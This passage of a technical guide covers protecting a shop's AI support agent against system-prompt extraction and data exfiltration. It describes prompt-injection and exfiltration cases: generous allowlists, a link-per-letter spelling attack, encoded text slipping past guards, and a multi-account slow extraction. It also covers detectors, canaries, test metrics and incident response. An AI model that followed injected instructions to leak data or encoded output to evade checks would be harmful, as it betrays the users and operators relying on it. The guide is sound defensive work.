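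Several companies have used allowlists that were too generous. Willison collected these examples in 2025 and 2026:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API. Researchers got the agent to upload files there using the attacker's API key, which put the files in the attacker's account.
- Superhuman, an email app, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. An attacker could make the agent submit private emails to a form.
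- Google's Antigravity coding tool allowed a site that lets anyone create an address and read the requests it receives.
- Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired. Researchers bought it and received customer data.

In each case the software approved a domain without checking who would receive the data. A better rule would also specify the permitted account and operation, such as uploading to Larkfield's own account with Larkfield's own key.

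Data can also leak through a permitted destination. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could include images from outside servers, and opening such an email sent data to an attacker.

Larkfield could restrict its email tool to the address on the customer's order. This would stop a malicious web page from sending the prompt to a stranger, but a customer could still have the prompt sent to their own address, so the company would still have to check the text of the email.

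### Typed arguments and information-flow tracking

A typed argument accepts only a particular kind of value, such as an order number or a choice from a list. Larkfield could replace the free-text email body with an order number and one of 20 approved templates. The agent would then have nowhere to put a paragraph from the prompt, though customers with unusual problems would get less helpful emails. Willison's example of a malicious tool shows why every field matters. The tool claimed to add two numbers but also had a text field, which an agent could fill with the contents of a private file.

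Information-flow tracking labels data and carries the label through each step. Lan and colleagues suggest labelling all web page content as untrusted. If that content influences a later tool call, the software labels the call untrusted too and can block it or ask for approval. The method could catch a call that leaks a four-character piece of a key, because it depends on where the call came from and not on what it contains.

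The system prompt is harder to track in this way because it is in the context every time the model runs, so it may influence every argument the agent writes. If the software labelled everything the prompt may have influenced as confidential, it would have to block every email.

Larkfield can avoid this problem by having a separate model run write the email. The main agent, which has the prompt, chooses an order number and a category such as "damaged goods". The separate run receives only those values, the order details and the public refund policy, so it can't copy the prompt into the email. Rahman and Kim tested a related design that keeps the secret away from the component that reads untrusted pages. None of the attacks succeeded, and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness. Zhang and Pei similarly recommend separating the tools that read memory from those that send data, but they didn't test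 the idea.

### What a permitted choice can still carry

Typed arguments leave a smaller leak. Suppose a tool accepts any of 1,024 product codes. Every code is valid, but if an attacker can see which one the agent picks, the choice can carry

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

At 10 bits a call, an attacker would need at least 180 calls to extract Larkfield's full prompt, using the earlier figure of 1,799 bits. They would need at least 27 calls for its rules (269 bits), but could extract the refund limit (about 9 bits) in one. These minimums assume that the agent follows the attacker's code without mistakes, which gets harder as the message gets longer.

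In July 2026, Willison described an attack that leaked a user's private data through the links Claude followed. Anthropic had stopped Claude's web-fetch tool from opening addresses that the model composed, so the model couldn't add private data to an address. But the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got the agent to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

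Paul's attack took information about the user, not the system prompt. Choosing one of 26 links conveys 4.7 bits, enough for one letter. Leaking Larkfield's whole prompt of roughly 4,500 characters would therefore take about 4,500 page visits, which a limit on visits would easily stop. But the refund limit has only two digits, so two visits could leak it, and a limit on visits is unlikely to stop that.

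OpenAI's approach leaves a similar gap. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, the software opens a page automatically only if its exact address is in an independent index of public pages. Otherwise, the user may get a warning. An address with a stolen sentence added to it wouldn't be in the index, but an attacker could still learn something by publishing many ordinary pages and seeing which ones the agent visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests storing pages for a few minutes or allowing one visit to each address per session. If each page stood for a letter, the attacker would then need a new page whenever a letter repeated. The same source also warns that OpenAI's own developers may not all know about the check or use it.

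Anthropic's tool still opens addresses that the user supplies. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a Larkfield customer who wanted the prompt could list several addresses on their own site and ask the agent to choose between them. If its agent had such a tool, Larkfield would need to approve the sites itself.

### False alarms and unreadable text

Larkfield's agent is supposed to tell customers about refunds, so many of its emails will resemble the refund section of its prompt. The company should remove from the protected text any sentence that already appears in its public policy. It can then test the check on past emails to see which ones the check would have blocked.

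Language models can raise many false alarms when they judge what an email is allowed to contain. In one AgentRaft test, three models each wrongly flagged between 34% and 45% of the data fields that a task needed when working on their own. A majority vote among the three reduced this to about 4%. The test covered users' personal data, and confidential rules may be easier or harder to spot. If Larkfield sent 5,000 emails a day and the vote wrongly flagged 4% of them, employees would have to review 200 a day. This is a good reason to use the vote only after a check that needs less computation has found something suspicious.

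Outgoing web and email traffic is normally encrypted, so a network device may be unable to read it. Larkfield avoids this problem by checking the argument before the tool encrypts it. Text that the agent has encoded or encrypted itself is harder to check. Rahman and Kim tested a guard that decoded outgoing text before checking it, but a simple letter-substitution code that the guard didn't recognise got past it every time. The model could reliably write five of the six encodings they tried. Larkfield should therefore reject text that its software can't read from any field meant for ordinary prose, even if nothing in the text matches the prompt.

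### Keeping the prompt away from the DLP service

To find leaked prompt text, the software needs something to compare tool arguments with. If Larkfield gives an outside DLP service the full prompt, another company holds a copy of it, along with the customer emails the service inspects. Dragos's canaries showed how prompts can leak from companies that only process them.

For exact matching, Larkfield can send the service hashes instead of text. Its own software hashes every run of eight consecutive tokens in the prompt, which gives 993 hashes for a 1,000-token prompt, and does the same for each outgoing argument. The service then looks for hashes that appear in both sets. With ordinary hashes, someone who stole the list could hash likely phrases and look for matches, so Larkfield should use a keyed hash and keep the key to itself.

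Hashes can't match a paraphrase. To compare meaning, the service would need the rules or their embeddings, and neither is safe to share. Larkfield should run this comparison itself or through the model provider, which already receives the prompt.

If each alarm record quotes the passage that triggered it, a month of alarms could contain most of the prompt, in a log that far more employees can read than can read the prompt itself. Recording the prompt version and the positions of the matching tokens instead would let an investigator look up the text in the registry.

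## Testing the defences together and responding to a leak

Larkfield could get good results from testing its reply filter, query detector and email check separately and still have gaps between them. It has to attack the complete service to find these gaps.

### An acceptance test

The test uses a copy of the live service with a planted prompt that the testers know. The prompt should be new, because a model might reproduce a public one from memory if it had trained on it. Nayan and colleagues took their secret prompts from a public collection, so their test had this risk. Larkfield can write its own prompt and draw some details at random for each attempt. For example, the prompt might set the number of days, from 1 to 100, after which the agent treats a scratch as ordinary wear. An attacker who had learned nothing about the prompt would have a 1 in 100 chance of guessing this number on each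 attempt.

A campaign is one attacker's attempt to extract the prompt, from the first query to a final guess. Larkfield sets the query budget beforehand, such as ten accounts each sending 20 queries a day for 14 days, or 2,800 queries in total. It can move the test system's clock forward to reset the daily limits without waiting two weeks.

A test of the defences must let the attacker adapt to them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested was designed to get past a defence, so their result shows only how well an instruction to refuse works against an unprepared attacker. Their threat model also treats a refusal as the end of an attack, although in the agent experiments the attacker started a new session. Larkfield should test with all the defences running and let the attacker see every refusal and try again.

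The test also has to include ordinary users. AdvGuard, the query detector, compares a group of queries with the others in the same stream, so its results depend on the surrounding traffic. Larkfield also needs to know how the defences affect ordinary customers, such as someone with a cracked lamp.

### Counting campaigns

When Nayan and colleagues mixed four families of attack with ordinary conversations, AdvGuard's recall was between 98% and 99.1%. That sounds close to complete protection, but suppose a detector stops each hostile query with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 90 queries gets at least one through with a probability of

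1 − 0.98⁹⁰ = 84%,

and one may be enough. AdvGuard's misses are not independent, because it closes a session once it flags a group, so this is not an estimate of how often AdvGuard fails. Larkfield can measure that only by running whole campaigns and counting how many succeed.

If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no leaks in *n* independent campaigns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. The limit is about 1% for 300 clean campaigns, 5% for 59 and 9.5% for 30. One leak in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Larkfield can't fix the fault, drop that campaign and report the other 299 as clean.

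The limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. Running one script 300 times against one prompt provides little more evidence than running it a few times, so the campaigns should vary in method and prompt. The testers should clear the detectors' records between campaigns and keep some attack methods out of the trials that Larkfield uses to tune its defences.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

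The testers should score the attacker's final guess and everything the agent sent out, including emails. The table lists seven measures they could use.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The guess must be identical to the prompt | A copy with one extra word |
| Substring match | The whole prompt must appear unbroken in the guess | A copy with one word missing |
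| ROUGE-L | Counts shared words in the same order | A faithful paraphrase |
| Embedding similarity | Compares numerical representations of the texts | One leaked rule in a long reply |
| Structural keywords | Finds the share of the prompt's tool names, key terms and constraints that the guess contains | Whether the rules around them are right |
| Functionality | Compares the agent's behaviour under the real and recovered prompts | Rules that no test question brings out |
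| Adversarial utility | Compares a later attack's success with and without the recovered prompt | Leaks that help only a competitor |

This version of exact match, from Nayan and colleagues, is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' version, which allowed extra text. Under either version, a partial leak can count as no leak. In one of Nayan and colleagues' tests, an output filter reduced PLEAK's exact matches to 4%, but the average ROUGE-L score was still 0.64.

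Li and colleagues show that ROUGE-L can also rank two guesses in the wrong order. Their example is an instruction to read a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One guess tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks. The other conveys the original meaning in different words and a different layout. The score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × longest common subsequence ÷ (length of original + length of guess).

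If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words and the first guess has 28, including 21 of the original's words in the same order. The first guess therefore scores 2 × 21 ÷ 50 = 0.84, while the faithful paraphrase scores 0.27. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual tokens, also gives a higher score to the guess with the opposite meaning, 0.97 against 0.87.

Comparing structural keywords might not correct this mistake, since the refusing version also mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary. Comparing functionality would, provided that someone asked the agent about a meeting. Li and colleagues used ten general questions for their chatbots, such as what the agent's role is. Larkfield should add its own questions, including one about a cracked lamp, and compare the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. When Li and colleagues compared both for agents, the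 prompts recovered by most of the older attacks produced similar text but completely failed to reproduce the right actions.

Adversarial utility is a subtraction:

success rate with the recovered prompt − success rate without it.

For ExtraHerO on chatbots, the difference was 63 percentage points, though part of that may come from the different wording of the two attacks. Larkfield should keep the wording the same and use an unrelated shop's prompt for comparison.

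Larkfield might count a campaign as a leak if the attacker recovers any confidential rule or at least 10% of the prompt's wording. It should also run some campaigns with the confidential rules removed from the prompt, to measure how much an attacker can guess from knowing how shops usually work.

### What the defences cost customers

False alarms from different defences add up. If the reply filter, query detector, retrieval limit and email check each interfere with a different 1% of customers, 4% of customers are affected. The test should therefore count affected customers across the whole service.

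Two kinds of delay matter. The first is the time a defence adds to each query. AdvGuard's average delay is short, but it holds up the slowest 1% of queries for about 99 milliseconds or more. It also handled only 22 queries a second in Nayan and colleagues' test, compared with 35 to 39 for the simpler filters. The second is the time a defence takes to respond to an attack. Larkfield should measure this in days, queries and prompt tokens already leaked.

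To measure usefulness, the testers can give the agent the same returns and complaints with the defences on and off, and compare how many it resolves correctly. Before seeing the results, Larkfield should decide how large a drop in correct resolutions is acceptable, so that it is less tempted to excuse a bad result.

### Which failures overlap

| Failure | Defences that miss it | What can still help |
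|---|---|---|
| One question produces a full copy | Query limits and analysis of related queries | Reply filter |
| A reply paraphrases one rule | Wording filters and planted strings | Comparison with a list of confidential rules |
| The prompt leaves in an email | Reply filter | Check on tool arguments |
| A customer infers a rule from refund decisions | Every check on text | Limits on claims in the refund system |
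| An attacker uses several accounts | Every control that works by session or account | Joint records for linked accounts |
| The model provider leaks its copy | Every check on Larkfield's own service | Canaries |

Two defences that miss the same attacks provide much less protection than you would expect from their separate scores. Suppose the reply filter and email check each miss 10% of leaks. If their misses were independent, 1% of leaks that had to pass both would get through. But if both use the same embedding model, and half of each one's misses are in a language the model handles badly, about 5.3% get through. A third check using the same model might not help at all.

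The defences also depend on the software that sends them queries. Nayan and colleagues assume that every query passes through AdvGuard and that the service assigns it to the right session. If Larkfield's phone app used an older route to the model, its queries would bypass all the checks on the main route. The testers should try every route, and switch off one defence at a time to see what the others miss.

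### One slow extraction

Suppose an attacker wants Larkfield's instructions for telling damage from wear, which are still in version 15 of the prompt. The attacker starts with account A, then adds B on day 5 and C on day 6. B and C share a delivery address. Each account sends six queries a day, one of them about how the agent judges damage. The events in the table are invented.

| Day | What happens | How the defences respond |
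|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts asking about damage | The classifier gives each query a low score, and A stays below 20 queries a day |
| 4 | A reply to A paraphrases one damage rule | The reply filter passes it, because most of the reply is about a lamp |
| 6 | C searches for staff guidance | The search tool returns only public articles, and the ledger records three passages |
| 9 | A reply to B contains encoded prompt text | The reply filter can't decode the text and lets it through |
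| 11 | A requests an email to a new address | The outgoing check finds two confidential rules, replaces the email and raises an alarm |
| 14 | Someone opens a web address planted in the prompt | The canary raises an alarm |

By day 14, account A has sent 14 related queries, B 10 and C 9. AdvGuard's graph analysis needs 30, so the total of 33 would be enough if Larkfield could link all three accounts. But it can link only B and C, by address, and they have sent 19 between them. The query detector therefore never raises an alarm, even if it keeps its records from one day to the next.

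The alarm on day 11 leads an employee to A's logs and the paraphrased rule from day 4. The canary provides a second lead, because Larkfield had put a different web address in each account's prompt and somebody opened B's. If the provider had leaked its traffic, addresses from many accounts would probably have triggered alarms. One address isn't conclusive, but B's log also contains the encoded reply from day 9.

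The employee can now search all accounts for queries like those from A and B, and the search finds C. Starting from two known accounts produces far fewer false matches than comparing every pair of accounts.

### Official guidance

Government guidance on AI incidents is still mostly general. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to update its advice on responding to cyberattacks against AI systems and to write separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says the agency's existing guide, last revised in 2025, is for all incident response teams. Farmer and Abutouq report in *Cyber AI Profiles* that a related draft on managing AI cybersecurity risks came out in December 2025.

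The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) covers how well an organisation can observe an AI system and how precisely it can control it. An organisation that can stop a system but can't tell what went wrong is likely to shut down too much. If Larkfield had no record of which account received which reply, it might have to switch off the whole agent.

The most detailed procedure comes from outside government, in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open. None of the framework's six sample playbooks specifically covers prompt extraction, so Larkfield has to adapt the general advice. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who may know little about generative AI.

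### When the canary fires

Larkfield should first copy its logs, which need to include the prompt version, the customer's messages, the model's settings and raw output, the retrieved passages and the tool calls. The Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre warns that without such records it can be hard to prove what data an attacker reached. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. This is especially important for agents with memory, because CoSAI's containment measures include resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history, which might destroy evidence that hasn't been copied.

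The company then revokes any real credentials that the leak exposed. It can do this while the logs are still being copied, since cancelling a key with the service that issued it doesn't erase the logs. It shouldn't wait for the investigation, because thieves can try a stolen key within seconds. The canary should stay active to record further use.

Next, Larkfield identifies which version of the prompt leaked and through which channel. Here the registry points to version 15 and account B, and the logs point to a chat reply. If no reply, email or retrieved file contained the leaked text, the company would have to investigate its provider, its contractors and its own staff.

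To contain the leak, Larkfield can answer all three accounts from a prompt that contains only public policy, rather than ban them and let the attacker learn which accounts have been found. It can also block emails to new addresses until it fixes the filter, while other customers keep using the agent. If text were still leaving by an unknown route, turning off the email tool for everyone would be reasonable. CoSAI advises deciding in advance who may disable a tool or restore an earlier version, which avoids having to find the right manager during an incident.

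The attacker still knows what kind of damage the agent accepts, so Larkfield has to change the rules that the leak weakened, for example by having staff inspect a random sample of damaged goods. It should also review claims made since day 4 for descriptions that fit the old rules suspiciously well. If the logs show that customers' personal data leaked too, the company will need legal advice on its duty to report the breach.

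Version 16 can then go live with the new rules, new canaries and a filter that decodes the day 9 reply. The usual two-day trial on a few accounts would leave the old rules in force for everyone else, so Larkfield may decide a shorter trial is worth the risk.

Rotation alone would be pointless here, because the attacker would still know the damage rules and could extract version 16 through the same gap in the filter. Rotation makes sense when Larkfield has already closed the gap and only the exact wording or the canaries need replacing.

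Finally, the company repeats the attack to check the fix. Microsoft notes that the same prompt may produce harmful output one day and something different the next, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the fix works. If the request to B originally worked 10% of the time, all ten of ten replays would fail 35% of the time even without a fix. It takes 29 replays to bring that probability below 5%.

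An adaptive attacker would also try other encodings, and the stricter filter might block more harmless replies. The 300 clean campaigns from before the leak don't cover either problem, so Larkfield has to rerun the acceptance test with the new attack included.
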